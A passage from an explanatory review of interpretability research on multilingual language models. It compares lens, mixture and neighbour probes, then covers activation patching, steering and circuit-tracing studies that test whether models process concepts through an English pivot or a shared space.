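The worked example shows how that could happen if the hidden state has a third number, equal to 1 when the prompt calls for a Chinese answer and 0 otherwise. The logit lens does not use this number, but a tuned lens could learn to add five times its value to the language component. That would turn the pure concept into (5, 10), which scores 5 for "flower" and 10 for 花, and the faint English copy into (3.8, 1.6), which scores −1 and 4. The Chinese word would then lead by 5 in both cases, even though the faint English copy contains the English word.

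A Chinese reading from the tuned lens still shows that the instruction to answer in Chinese has reached the layer being read. The lens applies the same $A_j$ and $b_j$ to every prompt at a given layer, so it can produce Chinese for one prompt and French for another only if the hidden states already differ in a way that reveals the output language. The same hidden state could also encode an English word.

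### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues measured how much the choice of probe matters by comparing the raw logit lens, the tuned lens and a third probe that doesn't use the vocabulary, across up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models' scores on INCLUDE, a multilingual question-answering benchmark, ranged from 25.9% (GPT-2 XL) to 55.0% (the instruction-tuned version of Apertus-8B).

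The third probe is a Gaussian mixture. For each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from up to 100 prompts per language and fitted one Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points, to each language. With equal prior weights, the probability that a new hidden state $h$ belongs to language $\ell$ is

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{k} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

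where $\mu_\ell$ is the centre of the language's cloud and $\Sigma_\ell$ describes its spread. A reading of "French" means that the state resembles those the model has when it reads French text.

The lenses need a different procedure for ordinary text, where no list of correct answers exists. Bayazit and colleagues decoded short continuations from the middle layers, starting halfway through each prompt, and passed them to GlotLID, a program that identifies languages. They fitted the tuned lens on text balanced across 27 languages. Every probe thus produced a distribution $q$ over languages for each prompt and layer, and three measures summarised it:

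- **Dominance** is the probability of the top language, $\max_\ell q(\ell)$.
- **Pivot rate** is the share of prompts whose top language differs from the language of the task.
- **Agreement** is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same top language.

On INCLUDE questions in ten non-English languages, the raw lens gave English the most probability, and a much larger share than it had in translation prompts with a fixed list of answers. Some of the English share may come from the scoring, since GlotLID has to assign a language even to fragments, and the researchers found some of the raw lens's output hard to interpret. The tuned lens moved probability to the language of the question, as expected from its training.

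The mixture probe also favoured the language of the question and gave English less probability than the raw lens did, especially in the third quarter of the layers. The gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, both kinds of probe gave English little probability in the late layers.

The mixture's readings followed a different course in each model:

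| Model | INCLUDE score | Mixture probe across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Dominance drops early and recovers; pivots to English and to other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | Dominance stays high in nearly all layers |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Dominance drops early and recovers; a temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Dominance stays low until late; pivots almost entirely to languages other than English |

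OLMo-2 is the hardest case to interpret with a single probe. Its hidden states stay in separate regions for each language, which suggests separate processing. Yet the lens often decodes another language from them with high confidence, which Bayazit and colleagues attribute to a lasting English bias in decoding. Both readings can be correct, because a state may resemble those for French text in most directions while "water" is still the output word that fits it best.

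For this reason, neither the mixture's weaker English signal nor the lens's stronger one is good evidence about whether the model uses an English pivot. The researchers fitted the probe to recognise the language of the input, so it would still label the model's state as French if that state held an English word alongside a record that the input was French.

Bayazit and colleagues compared ten checkpoints each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, and agreement between the lens and the mixture stayed low throughout. In OLMo-2, the mixture separated the languages from the earliest checkpoint, while the dominance measured by the lens took the first 20–30% of training to settle. In Apertus, both changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training. Most of the change in both models was in the late layers.

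Neither instruction tuning nor the subject of the questions made much systematic difference to the readings. The researchers had expected instruction tuning to push the readings towards English, because it often uses less multilingual data than pretraining. Adding candidate languages lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, but spreading the same probability over more options has that effect.

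Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the languages was very low-resource. The greater limitation is that nobody knows the true internal language of a hidden state, or whether it has one, so the study can show that probes disagree but not which is right. Bayazit and colleagues also made no interventions, which could have tested whether the model uses what each probe finds.

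### When the mixture loses track of language

The Gaussian mixture has a distortion of its own. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, introduced the method to test whether one language mediates the others. They reasoned that if a model translated everything into English internally, hidden states from other languages should fall inside the English cloud. They defined the dominance of a target language $T$ as the average probability that the mixture assigns to $T$ when the model reads one of the other languages. (Bayazit and colleagues use the word differently, for the probability of the top language.)

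Shani and Basirat tested mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion) on 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages. Dominance was close to zero in the first and last layers, and around 0.1 in the middle layers for nearly every language, including English. The tokens that fitted another language's cloud most decisively were mostly punctuation and proper names. Among English and French nouns, they were largely cognates and loanwords such as *decade* and *club*. Shani and Basirat conclude that the middle layers form a shared space with no dominant language.

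A score of 0.1 is hard to interpret with nine languages, because a probe that could not tell them apart would give each one $1/9 \approx 0.11$. The mixture still partly separated the languages. When the researchers assigned each token to its best-fitting cloud, the correct language was the most common choice for all nine languages in both models. But in mGPT, between 15% and 35% of the tokens from every other language went to Hindi, and less than 5% went to English. Shani and Basirat suggest that Hindi's script, punctuation or tokenization might be responsible, but they have no firm explanation. A quirk in the probe is a much more plausible cause than mGPT thinking in Hindi.

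*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) identifies anisotropy as a likely source of such quirks. Hidden states tend to share a large common component and to vary most along a few directions. The common component makes unrelated states look alike. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. In the models Holmström and colleagues examined in detail, random pairs of hidden states had average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99.

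The few directions of high variance make the mixture's results misleading. Before fitting it, researchers usually compress the hidden states with principal component analysis, keeping just enough of the highest-variance directions to account for 98% of the total variance. In many of the 21 models that Holmström and colleagues tested, this left only two directions at the layer where languages seemed to overlap most. When they trained a simple classifier to identify the language, its accuracy was at chance on the directions that were kept and 96–99% on those that were discarded. The languages seemed to overlap in the mixture because the compression had removed what distinguished them.

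The table compares four of the models. The overlap score is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. Neighbour mixing, or Interlingual Local Overlap, measures how many other languages appear among each token's five nearest neighbours in the full hidden state. Transfer is the average accuracy on five tasks in other languages after training in English.

| Model | Mixture overlap | Directions kept | Neighbour mixing | Transfer |
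|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 1,702 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 3,477 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The mixture gives XGLM, a multilingual model, about the same score as OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English. Neighbour mixing separates the two, and across all 21 models its rank correlation with transfer was 0.90, against 0.52 for the mixture. Neighbour mixing is good evidence that the languages share a space, but because it treats all languages alike, it can't show whether that space is neutral or biased towards English.

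Both earlier studies used the same 98% threshold. Holmström and colleagues saw the compression to two directions in several models, including the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM, so Shani and Basirat's evenly spread scores may be partly an artefact. Bayazit and colleagues mostly used other models. Still, a mixture that could no longer distinguish languages would have low dominance and a nearly arbitrary top language, and with ten or more candidates, most of its wrong choices would be languages other than English. The early and middle layers of Apertus fit this pattern, though real mixing of languages would look similar. OLMo-2 does not, because its mixture separated the languages with confidence.

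### Languages as offsets, grammar as shared directions

If a hidden state contains both shared and language-specific information, the language a probe assigns to it depends on which part the probe reads. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, separated the two parts in XLM-R, an encoder trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they computed the average hidden state and the directions in which states varied around it. Half of the languages needed no more than 335 of the 768 available dimensions.

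They then projected one language's hidden states onto another language's set of directions, which made the model much worse at predicting words. But when they first shifted the second language's set to pass through the first language's average, projecting in the middle layers made predictions only moderately worse. So the languages varied in similar directions around different averages. In layer 8, the Spanish and Chinese sets differed by the equivalent of a rotation of about two degrees.

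The language averages affect the output. Chang and colleagues shifted hidden states from one language's average to another's and restricted them to the target language's directions. The share of predicted tokens in the target language rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%. Other directions encoded a token's position or part of speech in much the same way for all languages. This is close to what Dumas and colleagues proposed for chat-era models, in which a representation is the sum of a concept and a language. It also suggests why the probes disagree. A mixture that keeps the offsets between languages will detect the input language, whereas a lens responds to whatever lines up with the output vectors.

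Testing for grammatical concepts depends less on English vocabulary. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features of number, gender, tense and similar categories in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of features. For each category in each language, such as plural nouns in German, they trained a classifier to detect the category and selected the 32 features that most influenced the classifier's decisions.

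For some categories, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the Llama classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small set of highly multilingual features accounted for most of the drop. Aya, the more multilingual of the two models, shared features across languages about as much as Llama 3 did.

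Translation into English words can't easily explain shared gender features. English marks gender on little besides a few pronouns, so a model that replaced *la table* with "the table" would lose the fact that the French noun is feminine. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the shared format may be concepts, although they think it is probably biased towards English.

Their test has weaknesses. It counted a feature as multilingual even if it mattered in only two languages, and removing features showed what the classifiers relied on, which may differ from what the model relies on. They also used the features to change grammar in the model's translations, which is more direct evidence of what the model uses. The autoencoders learned from mostly English text, so they may have been worse at finding features that English lacks. That would make the overlap between languages look larger than it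 is.

### Pivots among programming languages

Researchers have made similar claims about models that write code. Some studies of hidden states identified C-like languages or Go as the pivot, while studies of behaviour pointed to Python, which models tend to fall back on when asked for another language. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) repeated the comparison with added controls for anisotropy and code length, using three models and 7,735 solutions to programming problems in 11 languages.

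Both controls mattered. Random pairs of programs had average cosines between 0.74 and 0.98, depending on the model and layer. Solutions averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust, and in one model the rank correlation between a language's code length and its similarity to English descriptions reached 0.96. Without a correction, ranking languages by closeness to English would largely have meant ranking them by code length.

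When Diera and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, no programming language was central in all three models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were consistently closest to English descriptions, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away. Shared words do not explain this order, because Java had the most words in common with the descriptions.

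They also tested how well each language would work as a pivot. For each candidate, they learned a rotation that mapped every other language's hidden states onto the pivot's. They then mapped a problem's solution in one language and 100 candidate solutions in another into the pivot's space, and checked how highly the matching solution ranked. PHP, C++, JavaScript, Ruby, Java and Go did almost equally well as pivots between programming languages, while Python came second to last. Ruby and Python did best when the query was an English description, so the most useful pivot depended on what it had to connect. Because the researchers imposed the pivot themselves, a high rank shows that a language's space preserves the relevant information, but not that a model passes through it.

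Comparisons between natural languages need the same controls, but some are less affected by a component common to all hidden states. Schut and colleagues' topic vectors are differences between hidden states, so the common component cancels out. Wu and colleagues test whether a sentence is more similar to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the translation's language, and a common component raises both similarities. Length is harder to rule out. Long sentences usually have long translations, so a translation could look more similar just because of its length, unless the unrelated sentence is equally long.

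## Can a concept be separated from its language?

Probes disagree about the language of a hidden state partly because they respond to different parts of it, and none of them shows which part the rest of the model uses. Activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another, can test this. For a source prompt $S$ and a target prompt $T$, the patch at layer $j$ is

$$h_{n_T}^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{n_S}^{(j)}(S)$$

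where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the last positions of the two prompts. Unlike a logit lens, which skips the later layers, a patch forces them to work with the copied state, so the output changes only if they use something in it. But a patch replaces the whole state, so a changed output does not by itself reveal which part mattered. Researchers get around this by choosing prompts that differ in known ways.

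### From *limone* to *libro*

Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B pairs of word-translation prompts. In the "book" and "lemon" example, the source prompt runs from German to Italian and the target prompt from French to Chinese. Each prompt contains five solved examples and ends with the quotation mark that opens the answer. For 200 pairs of prompts, the researchers copied the hidden state at that quotation mark from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. They measured the result by adding up the probabilities of all the translations listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. They excluded pairs whose words shared a first token.

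| Patched layer | Output | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) | target prompt | source prompt |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) | source prompt | source prompt |

*Limone* is not the correct answer to either prompt. By layer 12, the state at the quotation mark encodes the instruction to write Italian but not yet the word to translate. The later layers still get that word from its own position in the French prompt, which the patch did not change. From about layer 16, the state at the quotation mark also encodes the concept, so copying it transfers both the concept and the instruction to write Italian.

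Before layer 12, the state seems to encode little more than the fact that an answer belongs at this position. When Dumas and colleagues copied this state from a prompt with the same layout but random words and languages, the model translated "lemon" into Chinese just as well.

The *limone* stage was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which probably determine language and concept in overlapping layers. The separation may also depend on which property researchers try to separate from language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that part of speech and language switch at the same layer in Aya Expanse, and are more closely tied in that model than in mGPT or Llama 3.

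### Averaging one concept over several languages

The *limone* result is compatible with two accounts. If concepts and languages are independent, the model identifies BOOK and then needs one route from concepts to words for each output language. If they are entangled, the model has a German version of BOOK and needs a separate route from each language to every other. Ten languages would require 10 routes under the first account and 90 under the second.

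To change the concept and keep the output language, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced that token's state in layer $j$ and every later layer, because the concept moves to the quotation mark over several layers. The model wrote "book" in Chinese with high probability, as long as the patch began no later than layer 15. Both accounts predict this, since even an entangled model could take the German version of BOOK and use its German-to-Chinese route.

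The accounts make different predictions about an average. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept and a language, averaging the states for one concept over $k$ languages gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If a model represents concepts separately from language, averaging its representations of BOOK across languages keeps the concept at full strength and blends only the languages. In a model that entangles the two, the average would mix several incompatible versions of BOOK, and a pathway specific to one pair of languages should work poorly on that mixture.

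Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations from five source prompts, with inputs in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose. They compare this to a majority vote because, if the model misinterprets a word in one language, the other four can outweigh the error. Averaging over five sets of examples in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. One of the five source words was in Chinese, the output language, which may have helped. A later experiment on another model avoided this overlap.

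They also tested whether the model could use the averaged state to do more than produce one word. They replaced the last token of a word in a dictionary-style prompt with the averaged state for another concept, and Llama 2 wrote a definition. They scored the definitions by how similar their sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) were to those of BabelNet's definitions. In English, Chinese and French, definitions from the averaged states scored about as well as those from ordinary prompts, or better. States from translation prompts worked about as well as those from definition prompts, which suggests that the representation is not specific to translation. However, the score measures similarity in meaning, so a definition can score well and still contain an error.

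The average also improved translation in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The idea that concepts are strictly entangled with language is therefore a poor explanation of how these models translate common nouns.

### Better translation or a different choice of meaning?

*When Meanings Meet* repeated the averaging experiment with 398 nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. None of the source prompts used English or either language of the target prompt. The researchers required the complete word to be correct, not just its first token, because different words such as "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

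For most pairs of languages, patching in the average gave accuracy comparable to or better than ordinary translation, even early in training. But native speakers who checked the outputs found that some of the gains came from the model choosing a different meaning of a word. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the patch could change the model's answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". It also changed the translation of Spanish *mañana* from "morning" to "tomorrow". In another case, the unpatched model copied French *tour* into English, while the patched model wrote "tower". Averaging removed these ambiguities because the other languages do not share them.

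The method worked less well for rare words. When the model translated from French or Spanish into English, patching produced more errors than ordinary translation on the least frequent nouns. Gains were largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. So even among nouns, access to the shared space varies by word and language.

A lexical English pivot could also produce these results, since the average might contain the English word "book". The researchers also tested states from prompts in which the model only copied an English word. If the shared representation were the English word, these states should have been the cleanest source, but for Chinese and Russian outputs they worked no better than the average over non-English languages, and sometimes worse. This is evidence against a lexical pivot, although the English state came from a single pair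 of languages and had no majority vote to correct its errors. A more direct test would change only the English word in the state, which is closer to what Anthropic did when it swapped individual features in Claude.

### Factual recall and the order of events

Translation prompts supply the concept and name the output language, but in factual recall the model has to find the answer itself. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, using prompts that combine a subject, such as France, with a relation, such as "capital of". They used XGLM and EuroLLM-9B, which are decoder-only models like Llama, and mT5, which reads the prompt with a separate encoder. They copied the last token's state from English prompts into prompts in other languages.

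One experiment used English and Spanish prompts with the same subject but different relations. For example, the English prompt might be "France's capital is", while the Spanish one asks for the official language of France. If the model answers *París* after a state is copied from the English prompt into the Spanish one, that state carries the relation "capital of" but not the instruction to write English. Another experiment kept the relation the same and changed the subject, so the Spanish prompt asked for the capital of Germany. If the model answers "Berlin", without the accent in the Spanish *Berlín*, the copied state carries the relation and English but not yet the answer, since otherwise the model would have written "Paris".

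The table gives the share of EuroLLM's outputs that followed each pattern.

| Language of the receiving prompt | Relation copied, language not (*París*) | Relation and language copied, answer not ("Berlin") |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Russian | 61.7% | 63.5% |
| Arabic | 52.8% | 65.7% |
| Spanish | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Vietnamese | 3.9% | 16.1% |

The *París* pattern appeared when the patch was in the middle layers, and the "Berlin" pattern appeared just before the model extracted the answer. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the last token's state first encodes the relation and then the output language, which together specify a function that later layers apply to the subject. An English "capital of" can work on a subject named in Russian or Korean, which suggests that the model represents relations and subjects in a largely shared format.

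In Dumas and colleagues' translation task, language came before content, while in factual recall, part of the content comes before the language. But the two tasks define content differently. In translation, the function is "write this in Italian", so the model needs the language before it can apply the function. In factual recall, the function also includes a relation, which the model can determine without knowing the output language. In both tasks, the item the model has to retrieve, LEMON or Berlin, reaches the last position after the language.

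mT5 did not show the two stages. The *París* pattern appeared in at most 6.3% of its outputs, and the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5's decoder has no reason to work in stages, because it can access the encoder's finished representations from every layer. The order therefore depends on the architecture as well as on the task.

The study included only facts that a model had already completed correctly in the relevant language. EuroLLM correctly completed 2,332 facts in English, 308 in Korean and 31 in Persian. The results therefore describe successful recall, and shared relations may be less useful when the model fails in a language it knows poorly.

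*Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes that models recall facts through an English-centred mechanism and convert the answer to the output language in late layers. The patches show that the instruction to write Spanish arrives before the answer, but this does not settle whether the proposal is right, because a model could carry that instruction and still retrieve the answer in a form closer to English.

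Qian and Scherrer, who found a general signal for English one layer before the content, used a control that helps separate language from content. They copied states from prompts that a model handled well into prompts with the same content that it handled badly, then repeated this with states from unrelated prompts. In Gemma 3 4B, states from unrelated sentences switched the output to English as effectively as states from the matching sentence, so the English signal did not depend on the content. But in a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matching state rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while states from other questions left it near the 25% expected by chance.

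Switching between related languages was much harder. At most 12% of outputs changed from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, and these changes took effect around layer 24. The patches covered only the last position, so the choice between related languages may depend on information elsewhere in the prompt. A single language vector added to a concept is probably too simple a model of what determines whether a network outputs Nynorsk or Swedish.

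### Interventions in English on code, images and sound

Wu and colleagues extended the idea of a shared space beyond languages. Their semantic hub hypothesis is named after a neuroscience theory in which a central brain region combines information from areas specialised in sight, hearing and other senses. In a language model, the middle layers would be the hub, shared by text, code, images and audio.

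The logit lens showed related English words for all of these inputs, though some readings were weak. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the lens favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word from layer 17 until layer 31. At commas in Python lists, Llama 2's middle layers favoured "and", which would continue the list in English but not in Python. In arithmetic, the English number word and the numeral had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral was more likely. In LLaVA, a model that processes images as well as text, the top token for a patch of plain colour named that colour in a little over 20% of cases at best. Audio clips were closer to their own labels than to unrelated ones, but the lens gave the words in the correct label a probability of only about one in ten thousand.

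Wu and colleagues then changed hidden states with vectors made from English words.

| Input | Change made with English words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 846 additions, such as 4=1+3 | Shift "three" towards "two" after the plus sign | Over 90% became a corrected sum, such as 4=1+2+1 |
| 159 Python calls of the form `range(end)` | Add "start" minus "end" | Up to 67% became `range(0, end)` |
| 48 two-colour images | Replace one colour's states with a vector for another colour | Over 80% of answers named the new colour and the unchanged one |
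| 1,000 animal sounds | Replace the animal's name with that of a mammal or non-mammal | The probability of "mammal" moved as intended, by up to about 15 percentage points |

These are the best results across the layers or intervention strengths tested. The arithmetic result is the most convincing because the model wrote 2 where it would have written 3 and then added 1 to make the sum correct, rather than just repeating the number implied by the intervention. The image test has a similar safeguard, since an intervention that merely made the model more likely to write "green" could also have disturbed its answer about the other colour.

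The interventions on language itself had much weaker effects. Wu and colleagues added the difference between "Good" and "Bad" to Llama 3's states as it continued Spanish and Chinese texts, then had a classifier score the sentiment. Spanish scores averaged 0.143 without steering and 0.159 with positive steering in English, with standard deviations of 0.022 and 0.026 over ten runs. For Chinese, the score went from 0.178 to 0.179. Negative steering also left Llama 3's scores within one standard deviation of the unsteered score. These effects are too small to support Wu and colleagues' description of steering across languages as consistently successful in Llama 3.

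The result was clearer in Llama 2, where negative steering in English lowered the Spanish score from 0.144 to 0.097, though positive steering barely changed it. Schut and colleagues' English steering vectors, built from whole sentences, are stronger evidence that English can influence output in other languages.

Several of the interventions used the output vectors of English words, and in the image test these vectors completely replaced the original states. Later layers can evidently use an English word vector in place of the model's representation of a colour. A lexical pivot would explain this, but so would a shared space in which the concept GREEN lies close to the word "green". So the result does not show that the model produces an English word when nobody intervenes.

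### Weakening the language component

If language and content are separate, it should be possible to remove some of the language and keep the reasoning. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tried this with ten models. For each layer, they computed the average hidden state for each language and found the directions in which these averages differed. With those directions as the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix $M_s$, the intervention is

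$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda M_s M_s^\top h$$

The product $M_s M_s^\top h$ is the part of the hidden state that lies along the language directions, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it the method subtracts. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ was between 0 and 0.4 in the middle layers, so the method weakened the language component by at most 40%. In the upper layers, the method strengthened this component again to help the model answer in the right language.

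| Test | Languages | Change in average accuracy, by model |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 11 | +0.5 to +3.5 points |
| XWinograd (common-sense inference) | 5 | +1.0 to +5.9 points |
| M-MMLU (general knowledge) | 8 | +0.5 to +4.0 points |

Every model improved on average in every test, which would be surprising if reasoning in each language depended heavily on that language's own directions. The size of the improvement is less certain. Zhao and colleagues chose the strengths by searching for the best results, which inflates the gains if they searched and scored on the same questions. They don't report a comparison with removing random directions. They also give two baselines for Qwen-2.5-3B on the Russian mathematics questions, 60.8% and 71.2%, so the gain was either 12.8 points or 2.4.

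English often improved too. On the mathematics test, R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B's English score rose from 79.2% to 84.8%, a larger gain than its average across all languages. If the method mainly helped the model use reasoning learned in English when working in other languages, English should have gained least. So some of the effect may come from a general change to the hidden states.

Stronger removal had the clearer side effect of making models answer in English more often. In the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, the share of Thai questions answered in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40%, while accuracy rose by more than 10 points. Switching to English, the language in which the model has had the most training, could explain much of that gain. It is less likely to explain the main results, where the share of answers in the right language stayed about the same or rose.

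Removing the language directions also moved the hidden states of other languages towards those of English, while the English states hardly changed. In Qwen, even the Chinese states moved towards English, although Qwen was trained on a great deal of Chinese. This could mean that what remains after removing language is closest to English. But Zhao and colleagues list only the ten non-English translations of their mathematics problems as the data for finding the language directions. If they left English out when finding these directions, the method would naturally change English states less.

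### Shared concepts can still be biased

The patching results make fully separate processing very unlikely for the tasks tested. They say much less about whether a concept means the same thing in every language. A hidden state could contain a third part, specific to one concept in one language:

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + r_{C,\ell}$$

For example, $r$ might contain the associations that "breakfast" has in Japanese but not in German. Averaging over five languages reduces each language's $r$ to a fifth of its strength, just as it removed the "avocado" sense of *avocat*. The test counts as a success if the model writes the right noun, so it could succeed whether $r$ was negligible or substantial.

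The shared part $z_C$ may also be biased. If a model learned BREAKFAST mostly from American texts, the concept could include cereal and toast in every language and still translate perfectly. Sharing the concept would then spread the bias, as Dumas and colleagues suggest may happen with Western cultural biases. Matching common words is not enough to show that other concepts match. In its bilingual training experiments, *Double Trouble* aligned the representations of separately trained models using common English words, and other concepts still differed.

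The choice of concepts limits the conclusions further. Dumas and colleagues took theirs from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, so every concept had a simple English name. The nouns in *When Meanings Meet* include some abstract ones, such as "poverty", but none of these experiments focused on concepts that have a word in one language and need a description in others. Dumas and colleagues give the example of German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Researchers could adapt their definition experiment to test this case by patching the state for *Waldeinsamkeit* into a French prompt and checking whether the definition includes both the solitude and the forest, or describes ordinary loneliness.

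## What do traced circuits show?

Circuit tracing is finer-grained than patching whole hidden states. Researchers break the states into features and work out how each feature affects other features and the output on a particular prompt.

### How an attribution graph works

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between token positions, and then a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to follow a computation neuron by neuron.

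Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs with features that are easier to interpret. They call it a cross-layer transcoder, because a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{(j)}$ is the hidden state that the MLP in layer $j$ reads, the transcoder computes

$$a^{(j)} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\, x^{(j)}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{(j)} = \sum_{k \le j} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to j)}\, a^{(k)}$$

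The vector $a^{(j)}$ lists how active each feature is, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. The output $\hat{y}^{(j)}$ imitates the MLP's output. Training rewards accuracy and penalises activity, so only about a hundred of up to 30 million features are active at each token position.

The imitation is far from perfect. When the researchers put their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model in place of its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add an error term to each MLP output, equal to whatever the transcoder missed, and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is a simple product:

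$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths from $s$ to $t$. An attribution graph maps these effects from the tokens of the prompt, through the features, to the output. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand.

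The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by strengthening or weakening features in the original and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The French prompt was *Le contraire de "petit" est* followed by an opening quotation mark, and the model continued with *grand*.

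The three graphs have the same outline. Features for small size are active at "small", *petit* or 小, and features for antonyms are active at the end of the prompt. Together they activate features for largeness. Other features track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and combine with the largeness features to produce the right word. The shared features also respond to concepts split across several tokens, such as *contraire*, which the model first assembles into a word.

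The researchers then replaced each part of the computation separately.

| Part replaced | Location | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, end of the prompt | Features for synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early features at the word "small" | Features for heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
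| Language | First few layers, end of the prompt | Features that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in that language |

If the model processed each language separately, it would be hard to explain why synonym features taken from an English prompt make it write a Chinese synonym. Earlier experiments that patched whole hidden states had already suggested that languages share concepts, but here the researchers changed only groups of features they had identified in advance.

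The synonym swap changed the answer only when the synonym features were about four times as active as in an ordinary synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times. The threshold was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the features have the same role in each. But if these features were the whole mechanism, their normal activation should have been enough. Some of the operation probably depends on features outside the group or on computation that the transcoder missed. A change this large could also push the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

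The graphs overlap less than the common outline suggests. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The count of 20 doesn't measure sharing across the whole model, because the researchers counted only features in groups they already considered multilingual.

The figure of 10 may be too low, for a different reason. Transcoders often split one concept into many narrow features, each active in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. So translations of one prompt can also activate different features and still use much the same mechanism.

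Shared features do not by themselves rule out a lexical pivot. If the model translated *petit* into "small", features for the English word would be active in all three languages too. The features chosen for the operand swap give some evidence against such a pivot. Many features seemed to respond only to the words "small" and "hot", but those with the most influence on the answer represented size and temperature, so the model was apparently using the meaning more than the word.

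### Sharing across whole paragraphs

To measure feature sharing beyond a few prompts, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If a paragraph activates 100 features in English and 100 in French, and 50 are the same, the score is 50/150, or 33%. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

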